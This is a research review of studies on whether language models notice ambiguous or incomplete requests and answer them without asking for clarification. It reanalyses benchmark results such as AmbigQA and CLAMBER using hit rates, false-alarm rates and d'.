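# Whether language models recognize ambiguous requests they answer without asking

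## Ambiguous requests and the ways to reply to them

Users often send language models requests that can mean more than one thing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?" The question does not mention a year, and different actresses played Annie in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Models often call such a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet answer it outright when simply asked the question. A common explanation is that training rewards answers but not clarifying questions. Alternatively, models may be poor at telling ambiguous requests from clear ones, they may recognize the ambiguity but fail to act on it, or answering may often be the better choice.

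A model can reply to the Annie question in five ways. It can assume one reading and answer without saying so ("Aileen Quinn"). It can answer and state the assumption ("Assuming you mean the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn"). It can give several answers and name the version each applies to. It can ask a clarifying question, whose answer would settle the intended reading or supply the missing detail. It can also decline to answer.

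Real replies mix these approaches. The judge model that Su and Cardie used to label replies counts a reply as asking if it contains any clarifying question, even next to a full answer. The ask rate, the share of replies that contain a clarifying question when the model is given only the request, is therefore a generous measure of asking. It doesn't measure how the other replies treat the ambiguity. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), Baan, Aziz and colleagues hand-labelled two small models' replies to 33 ambiguous questions from the *AmbigQA* dataset (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020). Few replies asked a question or refused, but only 15 to 20% answered without any hint of which interpretation they used. Another 45 to 54% stated at least part of the interpretation ("In the US..."), and roughly 24 to 30% gave several answers. The sample is tiny, and the hints are easily lost, since they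 disappeared in four of five examples that the paper prints when the model was asked for a one-sentence answer.

A model can also name the reading it answers without recognizing that there are others. It may write "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" only because such sentences are usually phrased that way. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for deep research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report. It uses the label "Assume" only where the agent acknowledged that something was missing and then stated its assumption. On one set of research questions with the important details removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked in 18.1% of runs, assumed in 7.6%, and showed no sign of noticing in 74.3%.

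Researchers do not agree that asking is the only proper reply. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models withhold an answer when they should, also accepts a reply that acknowledges the ambiguity and answers each interpretation. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that format, with each answer next to its interpretation. Without the interpretations, a user who gets "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire" has to guess which answer belongs to which interpretation.

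### Ambiguous, underspecified, or neither

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. An underspecified request leaves out information needed to do what the user wants, whether or not its wording is ambiguous. The Annie question is both. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, classifies a request as ambiguous if it allows several different but complete answers, and as underspecified if nobody can carry it out without the missing information.

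That second half is too strong for ordinary use, as an example from Wen and colleagues shows. They took a question about the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy, and deleted the mention of tonsillectomy. The shortened question was still readable and had one literal meaning. An agent answered it at length, mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score on the original question's marking scheme fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Deleting "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema did not lower the score, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. Whether a missing detail matters depends on what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the wording alone.

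Single words show the same contrast. "Bat" has two unrelated meanings, while "animal" has one meaning that covers dogs and many other things. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models on text with invented words of both kinds, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmelade", and "papango" for "papaya" and "mango". The models' internal representations settled on one meaning for words like "structalade" but stayed general for words like "papango".

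Many papers combine both notions into one. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous when it has more than one valid solution. It describes the user by a set of preferences, the smallest set of specifications that leaves a single solution. If a request mentions seniority, for instance, the preferences have to specify whether that means age, rank or joining date, and where the threshold lies. When the possible solutions are endless, the set contains only what the user cares about, and any reasonable assumption will do for the rest. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, calls the rest "indifferent underspecification", as in "use any reasonable color scheme". A clarifying question about the colors would waste the user's time.

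Some questions are neither ambiguous nor underspecified, but a model still should not simply answer them. "Who played Annie in the 1882 film?" rests on a false premise, since there was no such film, and the model should correct it. Nobody can answer "Who will play Annie in 2060?" "Who played Annie in the 1999 version?" is clear and has an answer, but a small model may not have learned it. Asking the user for clarification doesn't help with any of these questions, because no detail is missing.

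A model can have trouble telling an ambiguous question from one it can't answer correctly. Baan and colleagues had models draw ten answers to a question, inspect them, and then choose whether to answer, ask or decline. Answers can differ because the question has several readings or because the model is making things up. Models sometimes mistook made-up answers for a sign of ambiguity. For example, when their answers named several actors for one role, they invented film adaptations to explain the different names, then asked the user which adaptation was meant.

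A model can also fail to ask about an ambiguous question because it knows too little. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film has one answer to give and no second reading to ask about. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers the question admits, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. Under their rule, a model should decline if it can produce none of the correct answers, answer if it can produce one, and ask if it can produce two or more. Larger models could produce more of the correct answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of the full set. The question is just as ambiguous for the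 user of a weaker model, but the gap in that model's knowledge is enough to explain why it doesn't ask, without any incentive to avoid asking.

### Two borderline cases

"Where is the Colosseum?" has at least three correct answers (Rome, Italy and Europe), so it is ambiguous if ambiguity means having more than one correct answer. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, object that all three answers are true at once. They propose a stricter test, under which a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all hold under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous by this test, because Tbilisi and Atlanta cannot both be the capital of the same Georgia. The Colosseum question is not ambiguous by this test or by the definition given above, because it has one reading with answers at different levels of detail. The distinction matters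 for Su and Cardie's category of "scope" ambiguity, which covers questions much like this one, such as "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (Europe, the Western Front, or a single battle). By the stricter test, a model that answers such a question without asking for clarification has done nothing wrong.

The other case is a question with one overwhelmingly likely reading. Baan and colleagues found that AmbigQA labels "What is the population of Venice Italy 2018?" as ambiguous, with one answer for the total population (260,897) and another for the population density (1,600 per square mile). Hardly anyone who types that question wants the density. The definition includes the word "plausible" to exclude such readings, so the question is clear. But there is no exact threshold for what counts as plausible, and people disagree about it. Another of their examples asks how long contestants get to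 answer on the quiz show Jeopardy. The annotated answers are 5 seconds for a regular question, 30 for the final round and 15 for the online contestant test. The last is far-fetched, but a viewer could well mean the final round. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), the report on a question-answering contest, describes a question that all three raters called ambiguous, though they disagreed about which of its readings were valid.

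### The construction of AmbigQA

Much of the evidence on ambiguity in question answering comes from AmbigQA, so it matters how its questions were labeled. Min and colleagues annotated 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia. (AmbigQA is the task and AmbigNQ the dataset, but many later papers call both AmbigQA.) Paid workers searched English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. When they found more than one, they rewrote the question once for each answer, changing as little as possible so that only that answer was correct. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" became one question about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square (4 November 2001) and another about the release in cinemas (16 November).

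The dataset is useful here because each rewrite specifies one reading of the question and changes little else. An experimenter can give a model the ambiguous question and a rewrite of it, then compare the replies.

Two workers annotated each development and test question, and a third checked and merged their work unless the two agreed exactly. A single worker annotated each training question. More than half of the development and test questions were given several answers, against 47% of the training questions, presumably because one person finds fewer answers than two. Whether a question is labeled ambiguous therefore depends partly on how thoroughly the workers searched. Min and colleagues note that many of the ambiguities only become apparent after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event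 (39%), as with the two Harry Potter dates, followed by unclear properties (27%) and unclear names (23%).

AmbigQA's labels have drawbacks for a study of whether models recognize ambiguity. The annotators recorded the answers that Wikipedia could support, and nobody knows what the person who typed the query meant. The annotators also had to turn questions that depend on the date into questions about up to three recent events, so "Who is the current chairman of the African Union Commission?" has three answers although "current" refers to only one person. Lee and colleagues counted 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but that are clear by Lee and colleagues' own test. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, chose not to convert the labels automatically for their own dataset of underspecified questions, because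 annotators had applied inconsistent thresholds and judging ambiguity depended so heavily on specialist knowledge. A low ask rate on AmbigQA therefore partly reflects questions that no sensible assistant would have asked about.

### The 2022 observation and the stages of training

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) gave an early statement of the puzzle in *CLAM*. They made 200 pairs of trivia questions by making one detail vague, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They showed a model a few examples marked as ambiguous or not, gave it a new question, and measured the probability it assigned to "True" as the next word after "This question is ambiguous:". If the model judged the question ambiguous, they added a line introducing a clarifying question, which the model then wrote. A second model, which had the original, unambiguous question,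 played the user.

This worked well enough for Kuhn and colleagues to remark that models can detect ambiguous questions but normally do not ask about them. Instructing the models to ask when a question was unclear hardly helped. The researchers conjectured that the models had seen few dialogues with clarifying questions in training, but left this for others to investigate. However, their questions were easy to classify because the labelled examples had shown the model what to look for, and a reader can tell from the text alone that "she" has nobody to refer to. The text does not reveal the two Harry Potter dates.

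Whether their conjecture or another is right depends on how developers train chat models, which they do in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example replies. Preference optimization then trains it towards replies that raters, or a model of raters, prefer. One main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the chat model so that its replies score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems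 with known answers or code that has to pass tests, and the program computes the reward.

Clarifying questions could become rare at any of these stages, for different reasons. Pretraining text and example replies may contain few of them, as Kuhn and colleagues supposed. Raters may prefer an answer to a question. A program that checks final answers has nothing to grade when the reply is a question. Only the last two would reward a model for answering. According to the paper, one of the two models in the 2022 experiments was only pretrained, and the other also had supervised fine-tuning. Neither had been through preference optimization, so raters' preferences probably did not keep them from asking.

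### The argument from incentives

Su and Cardie nevertheless put the weight on reward. Training, they argue, pays for replies that human raters find helpful, and where showing uncertainty does not pay, models "learn to hide that awareness". Their experiments compare finished models and do not vary the training, so this is their interpretation of the gap and not something they measured. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

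1. The model can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones.
2. That recognition is available while the model answers.
3. Asking would have served the user better.
4. Training rewarded answering and so lowered asking.

From these it would follow that incentives, more than missing ability, explain the silence.

Each premise can fail separately. A model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will flag the Annie question too, so the first premise also needs evidence from clear questions. The second is open to doubt because the prompt that elicits the judgment also helps the model make it. Su and Cardie's prompt explains what an ambiguous question is and asks for a list of interpretations, and a user who wants to know about Annie does neither. The third depends on how much a clarifying question inconveniences the user compared with a wrong guess. The fourth requires comparing the same model before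 and after a stage of training. It could be false even if the other three are true, since a model trained on few examples of clarifying questions may not ask them even if it was never rewarded for answering without asking.

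## Judging a question ambiguous and answering it anyway

Su and Cardie asked ten models to answer a set of questions and, separately, to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, whose annotators had found several readings for 575 of them and a single reading for 425. They also used 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions, about 4.3 per question, each meant to have only one reading. Six of the models were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), two were from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku), and two were small open models from Alibaba (Qwen2.5 7B and 14B).

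The judging prompt lists four signs of an ambiguous question and four matching signs of a clear one. An ambiguous question can be interpreted in several ways, has several possible correct answers, lacks the context to settle its meaning, or could refer to different entities, periods or contexts. The model states its verdict, explains it briefly and, if the verdict is "ambiguous", lists the possible interpretations. In the answering task, a separate judge model read each reply and marked whether it contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. Su and Cardie ran both tasks with the question alone and again with retrieved passages.

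Given only the question, nine of the ten models called between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, while GPT-4 called 15% of them ambiguous. When the same models were given those questions to answer, they asked for clarification between 0.2% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 4.9% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time, and seven of the ten asked less than 1% of the time. GPT-4o called about 462 of the 575 ambiguous questions ambiguous and asked about three. It therefore judged at least 459 questions ambiguous in one run and, in the other, either answered them without asking for clarification or failed to answer.

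Models that asked more often were not always responding to ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, 5.4% of the clear ones and 5.3% of the rewrites. Qwen2.5 14B also asked more often about clear questions (2.8%) than about ambiguous ones (1.9%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most selective, asking for clarification on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions (about 13) and 0.2% of the clear ones (about one).

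### Counting the false alarms

GPT-4o's hit rate, the share of ambiguous questions it called ambiguous, was 80%. That alone doesn't show that it recognizes ambiguity, because a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all 575 ambiguous ones. We also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clear questions that a model calls ambiguous. GPT-4o judged only 38.1% of the clear questions correctly, so its false-alarm rate was 61.9%.

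Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on ambiguous questions and the accuracy on clear ones. Guessing or giving the same verdict every time gives 50%. For GPT-4o it is (80.3 + 38.1) / 2 = 59.2%. GPT-4 was right on 15.0% of the ambiguous questions and 94.1% of the clear ones, which gives 54.6%. The balanced accuracies and d' values (explained below) in the table are calculated from Su and Cardie's published percentages. All rows are for questions without retrieved passages.

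| Model | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Rewrites called ambiguous (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | d' | Ask rate on ambiguous questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 62.2 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 61.9 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 47.2 | 59.9 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 59.2 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
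| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 54.6 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 53.6 | 0.19 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 52.4 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 45.9 | 52.4 | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 0.04 | 1.9 |

Balanced accuracy ranges from about 51% to 62%. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about three points either way, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and the two Qwen models are not reliably better than chance. Calling every question ambiguous would give an ordinary accuracy of 57.5%, and only four of the ten models beat that.

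The gap between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it is much smaller after accounting for false alarms, though most of the models still have one. GPT-4o's hit rate is about 80 points higher than its ask rate, but it also calls 61.9% of clear questions ambiguous, so only 18 points of its hit rate depend on whether the question is ambiguous. Across the ten models, the difference between hit rate and false-alarm rate ranges from 1.5 points (Qwen2.5 14B) to 24 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The difference between how often a model asks about ambiguous questions and how often it asks about clear ones is at most about two points.

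If GPT-4o asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would do so for 725 of the 1,000 questions, including 263 clear ones. Of the questions it flags, 64% are ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of all the questions, so its judgment is only slightly better than picking questions at random.

### The same sensitivity with opposite leanings

GPT-4 labels almost no questions ambiguous, while GPT-4o labels nearly all of them that way. Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether the models differ in their ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for ambiguity, and that the model says "ambiguous" when the evidence passes a threshold. It also assumes that ambiguous questions give more evidence on average, though some clear questions give more than some ambiguous ones.

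Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. So z(0.5) is 0, and z is negative for smaller shares. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say "ambiguous". The formulas assume that both groups of questions follow bell curves of equal width.

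For GPT-4o, z(0.803) is 0.852 and z(0.619) is 0.303, so d' is about 0.55 and c is −0.58. For GPT-4, z(0.150) is −1.036 and z(0.059) is −1.563, so d' is about 0.53 and c is +1.30. The sampling error on each d' is around 0.2, so these data don't show a difference in sensitivity between the two models, but GPT-4o labels questions ambiguous more readily than GPT-4 does.

A d' of 0.55 means that if we drew one ambiguous and one clear question at random, the model would have more evidence of ambiguity for the ambiguous one about 65% of the time. Even with the best threshold, balanced accuracy would be about 61%. GPT-4o is already close to that. GPT-4's threshold is so high that its balanced accuracy falls short of 61% and makes it look less able than GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini's d' is only about half as large.

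Other judgments show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their balanced accuracies are similar, at 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it in most cases, including many where it should not. Making both models more willing to call the tool would therefore help gemma-2-9b and hurt Phi-3.5-mini. A model with a low hit rate can also be more sensitive than its verdicts suggest. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether people or AI systems had written short German chat messages. None of the models identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI-written message above a human one between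 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Su and Cardie asked for a verdict without a confidence rating, so their data can't show whether GPT-4 also has sensitivity that its verdicts don't reveal.

A model can also favor one answer because it prefers the word itself. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions so that "No", rather than "Yes", meant that the model should act. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". GPT-4 may similarly favor the word "unambiguous", and reversing the question in the judging prompt would show whether it does.

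We can calculate d' for asking in the same way, counting clarifying questions instead of verdicts of "ambiguous". *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) calculates it for refusals, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make z infinite, the paper uses a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. GPT-4o asked for clarification on three ambiguous questions and no clear ones, so its corrected d' is about 0.53. If it had also asked about one clear question, its d' would be 0.19. These are too few cases to tell whether its asking is more or less sensitive to ambiguity than its verdicts.

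The threshold, c, is easier to compare. For GPT-4o, it is about 2.8 for asking and −0.58 for the verdict, so the model needs much stronger signs of ambiguity to ask about a question than to judge it ambiguous. Neither d' is high, but poor sensitivity alone doesn't explain this difference, because a model can be bad at telling ambiguous from clear questions and still ask about most of them.

### Whether the clear questions are really clear

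When a model calls a "clear" question ambiguous, the false alarm may often be correct. AmbigQA counts a question as unambiguous if the workers found only one answer to it, and people who have settled on one reading often fail to see another. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions about images, makes this point about its own annotators. In its pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on which examples were ambiguous 79.5% of the time. Perfect agreement would have been odd, since the study was looking for questions that different people had read differently. In AmbigQA, Min and colleagues scored the overlap between two workers' answer lists at 60.8 out of 100, and the workers who checked the lists made changes for 24% of the questions.

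AmbigQA also marks some questions as ambiguous that have only one answer. Tang and colleagues found such questions when they went through the dataset by hand to build a cleaner set of 100. "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" has two rewrites only because it asks for two things. "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has rewrites for 2014, 2016 and 2017, although "latest" picks out one version. A model that calls these questions clear is wrongly scored as missing an ambiguity. The number of ambiguous questions also depends on the definition. Under their stricter definition, Lee and colleagues classed only 414 of 1,679 AmbigQA questions as ambiguous. AmbigQA's workers could also skip questions that were too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?", so the dataset probably lacks some of the cases that are easiest to recognize.

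These errors lower the measured sensitivity, but they would have to be very common to explain the false alarms. Suppose GPT-4o really flags only 10% of clear questions, and flags overlooked ambiguous questions as often as the labeled ones, at 80.3%. About 74% of the questions labeled clear would then have to be ambiguous to produce the observed false-alarm rate of 61.9%. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 64%. If overlooked ambiguities are subtler than the labeled ones, and models flag them less often, both percentages would have to be higher.

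Tang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the questions AmbigQA labels clear are clear. They gave newer models 100 AmbigQA questions with at most one reference answer and asked for every answer that could be correct under some reasonable reading. GPT-5.5's list matched the reference exactly for 84 questions, so it proposed extra answers for at most 16. GPT-5.4 mini matched 59 and Qwen3-30B matched 40. If most of the clear questions had hidden readings, the strongest model should have found more of them than the weaker ones did. The weaker models' extra answers are more likely to be mistakes than signs of real ambiguity.

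The rewrites are a more direct test, since the people who wrote them had already seen the ambiguity and tried to remove it. Many of the models still called them ambiguous. GPT-4o flagged 65.4% of the rewrites, a slightly higher share than for the unrelated clear questions, and GPT-4.1 flagged 52.2%. When the rewrites replace the clear questions, balanced accuracy ranges from about 54% to 62%, nearly the same range as before. But the two Qwen models improve from 51% and 52% to about 60% and 61%, so their scores depend considerably on which clear questions are used.

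Some of these verdicts are fair, because a rewrite can also be ambiguous. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one rewrite of a question about "the girl" in the video for ZZ Top's "Legs" still fits three different women. A rewrite such as "What is the latest version of iPhone software, released in 2016?" is confusing enough that a model could reasonably object to it. Tang and colleagues do not estimate how many rewrites have such faults, but it is hard to believe that close to two thirds do.

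All ten models called fewer questions ambiguous after the missing detail was added. The drop ranged from 7 points (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 23 points (GPT-4.1). This is some evidence that the models recognize ambiguity, but the rewrites are also usually longer and more specific than the originals. A model that treats specific-sounding questions as clear would show the same drop without recognizing that the original had a second reading.

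The task was also hard. In the judging runs without passages, the models had to recall ambiguities that AmbigQA's workers had found on Wikipedia. When Min and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to classify the questions as ambiguous or not from their text alone, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Models with low sensitivity on AmbigQA may therefore do better when a request's wording makes the missing detail obvious.

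### What retrieved passages changed

Giving the models passages about the subject, which should help if the problem is a lack of information, improved their answers but made clarifying questions even rarer. Accuracy on clear questions rose for nine of the ten models, by as much as 30.6 points for Qwen2.5 7B, while GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 60.9%. No model asked about ambiguous questions more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ask rate on them dropped from 2.3% to 0.3% and Haiku's from 4.9% to 2.4%, and four models never asked for clarification on them.

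Su and Cardie conclude that passages widen the gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it, though they found that passages did little to improve models' judgments of whether a question was ambiguous. The hit rates alone don't support the wider gap for most of the models. With passages, six of the ten called fewer ambiguous questions ambiguous, and for each of those six the hit rate fell more than the ask rate. GPT-4o's hit rate fell by 17.9 points, to 62.4%.

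GPT-4o's false-alarm rate fell even more, by 26.1 points to 35.8%, so its balanced accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.3%. Balanced accuracy improved for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the average over the ten rose from 56% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 67.2%. When we count false alarms, then, the passages helped nine of the ten models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Eight of those nine asked less, and GPT-4.1 asked as rarely as before, so the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it widened for all nine. GPT-4o's criterion also moved from −0.58 to 0.02, almost exactly the midpoint, so its readiness to call questions ambiguous was not fixed.

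When given passages, most of the models were worse at telling an ambiguous question from its own rewrites, and average balanced accuracy on that comparison fell from 57.5% to 53.7%. Qwen2.5 7B called 68% of the originals and 46% of the rewrites ambiguous without passages, but 69% of each with them. With passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo called more of the rewrites ambiguous (87%) than the originals (81%).

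One possible explanation is that the models' judgments depend more on the passages than on the question. Passages about *The Jungle Book* are likely to mention both the 1967 and the 2016 film, whether or not the question names one of them. A model that labels a question ambiguous because the passages mention two films would be better at distinguishing questions about *The Jungle Book* from questions about a subject with only one version than at recognizing when a rewrite specifies the film. Su and Cardie similarly suspect that the models rely on superficial signals and do not reason over the passages. Their experiment doesn't test this, but the results for the rewrites fit it well.

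### The judging prompt, the judge and the models

The judging prompt lists signs of ambiguity that, taken literally, are easy to find, since most factual questions could refer to different periods or contexts. Models can be very sensitive to such hints. Laubrock told models how common AI-written texts were and found that most chat models shifted their answers by more than the stated change in the odds justified, while their base versions shifted by less. When Lee and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B instructions that mentioned ambiguity, it did not correctly identify any of the clear questions in their set of factual questions. A high hit rate with a prompt like Su and Cardie's may therefore reflect the model's response to the suggestion as much as its ability to recognize ambiguity in the question.

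But the prompt describes clear questions at the same length as ambiguous ones, and with the same instructions, GPT-4 labeled 94% of the questions clear while GPT-4o labeled most of them ambiguous. If the prompt does suggest an answer, its effect varies widely between models. The prompt's format may even make the models' verdicts worse. It asks for the verdict before the explanation and the list of interpretations, so a model without a separate reasoning step must judge the question before it has written out any interpretations.

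The reply labels are also inconsistent. The judge model had to mark a reply as "only answered" if it contained an answer and neither a refusal nor a clarifying question. For GPT-4.1 on ambiguous questions, the judge found answers in 99.5% of replies, clarifying questions in 0.3% and no refusals. At least 99.2% should then count as "only answered", but the published figure is 91.7%. The other models show similar shortfalls. The judge assigned this label itself, and its instructions also describe such a reply as a "pure, direct answer", so it may have excluded replies with caveats or stated assumptions. Some replies fit no category. On clear questions, the judge found no refusals or clarifying questions in Qwen2.5 7B's replies, but it found answers in only 83.1% of them.

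These inconsistencies don't change the main result. Even if every reply without the "only answered" label contained a clarifying question, the ask rates on ambiguous questions would be between 7.5% and 19.1%, far below the hit rates of nine of the models. For GPT-4, the upper limit would be 14.3%, almost equal to its hit rate of 15.0%, so the gap between its two rates depends on the labels being roughly right.

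An appendix table gives results for a run with a "refuse if ambiguous" option. GPT-4o answered 53.6% of the ambiguous questions correctly in that run, compared with 53.4% in the ordinary one. So it refused at most 46.4% of them, although it calls 80.3% of them ambiguous when asked whether they are. The table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the main results are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safest to leave the Claude models out of comparisons between the runs.

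By late 2026, all the models in the main results are old. The most recent, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from the early days of ChatGPT. Unlike many newer models, none writes out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. The study is good evidence that this gap existed in a range of widely used chat models, but not that current models would show the same percentages.

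### From the gap to its cause

Su and Cardie think models recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it because training doesn't reward them for doing so. They suggest new reward functions that would.

The experiment shows that a model can judge a question ambiguous and still answer it without asking, but it doesn't show why. Su and Cardie studied only finished models and did not check whether a reward model would score a clarifying question below an answer. Comparing the ten models with each other can't explain the behavior either, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in size, data and much else besides the rewards they received.

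The verdicts also don't justify the word "know". A model that flags 80% of ambiguous questions and 62% of clear ones distinguishes them only weakly. If unnecessary questions annoy users enough, it could be reasonable for such a model to hardly ever ask, even if its training rewarded useful questions and useful answers equally. Missing knowledge may also play a part. GPT-4.1 answered every rewrite correctly for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions, so it seldom had all the correct answers to choose from.

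GPT-4o very readily calls a request ambiguous when asked to judge it, but very rarely asks a question when asked to answer it. Training that rewards answers over questions could well explain this difference in thresholds. Example dialogues in which assistants almost never ask questions would also produce it, as would a judging prompt that raises a possibility the model doesn't otherwise consider. Su and Cardie's results don't distinguish among these three explanations.

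## How well models tell incomplete requests from complete ones

AmbigQA is a hard test of recognition, but some other datasets leave out information whose absence is easier to notice. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cuts error messages and code out of software bug reports. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides facts needed to solve a logic puzzle or an equation. If models can't tell incomplete requests from complete ones even in these datasets, they may fail to ask because they don't notice that information is missing.

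### Noticing, locating and asking

Asking a useful clarifying question takes three abilities. Suppose a 35-year-old patient has pain in the upper limb and wants to know the most likely diagnosis. The model first has to notice that this description doesn't settle the diagnosis. Then it has to locate the facts that would settle it. In a sample dialogue by Huang and colleagues, these are where the pain is worst, whether the fingers change color in the cold, and whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends. Finally, the model has to ask well, with a question the patient can answer, such as "Does your finger catch when you bend it?" rather than "Do you have stenosing tenosynovitis?" (the medical name for trigger finger, the diagnosis in this case).

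Most detection scores measure only whether a model detects that information is missing from a request. A model that can do only this can respond to a patient with "I need more information", but it can't specify what information.

### CLAMBER and the models of 2023

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contains about 12,000 requests and divides the ambiguous ones into three groups, with eight categories in total. "Epistemic misalignment" covers unfamiliar names, such as "Samsung Chromecast", and sets of labeled examples that fit two different rules. "Linguistic ambiguity" covers words with several meanings and pronouns with no clear referent. "Aleatoric output" covers requests that lack a detail about a person, time, place or something else, such as "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" The unfamiliar names are closer to false premises than to ambiguity, so the benchmark's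 definition is broader than this report's.

The clear requests were AmbigQA questions with a single answer, instructions that GPT-4 had labeled clear, and ambiguous requests rewritten to remove the ambiguity. Four language experts checked each item, and a fifth settled their disagreements. Zhang and colleagues then had five models judge 3,600 of the requests, about half of them clear, so the accuracy figures also reflect how often the models mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones.

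ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) did best, with an average accuracy of 54.3% across four types of prompt. Vicuna 13B and three versions of Llama 2 averaged between 46% and 52%, and tended to call everything ambiguous. On the pronoun items, two of the Llama models, when given examples, scored exactly 50% with an F1 score (averaged over both labels) of 33.3, the same scores a model would get by giving every item the same label.

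Chain-of-thought prompts, which make a model write out an analysis before its verdict, raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.4% but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 55.5% to 51.0%. Llama also became more overconfident, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy growing from 28 to 45 points. Few-shot prompts, which include solved examples, didn't help ChatGPT until they contained about twelve examples. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models were of limited practical use for identifying ambiguity.

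ChatGPT's accuracy at telling requests that lack a detail from clear ones was between 63% and 69%, which has been described as excellent. But each type of missing detail had 200 ambiguous requests, tested alongside the same 800 clear ones, so a model that labeled every request clear would have scored 80%.

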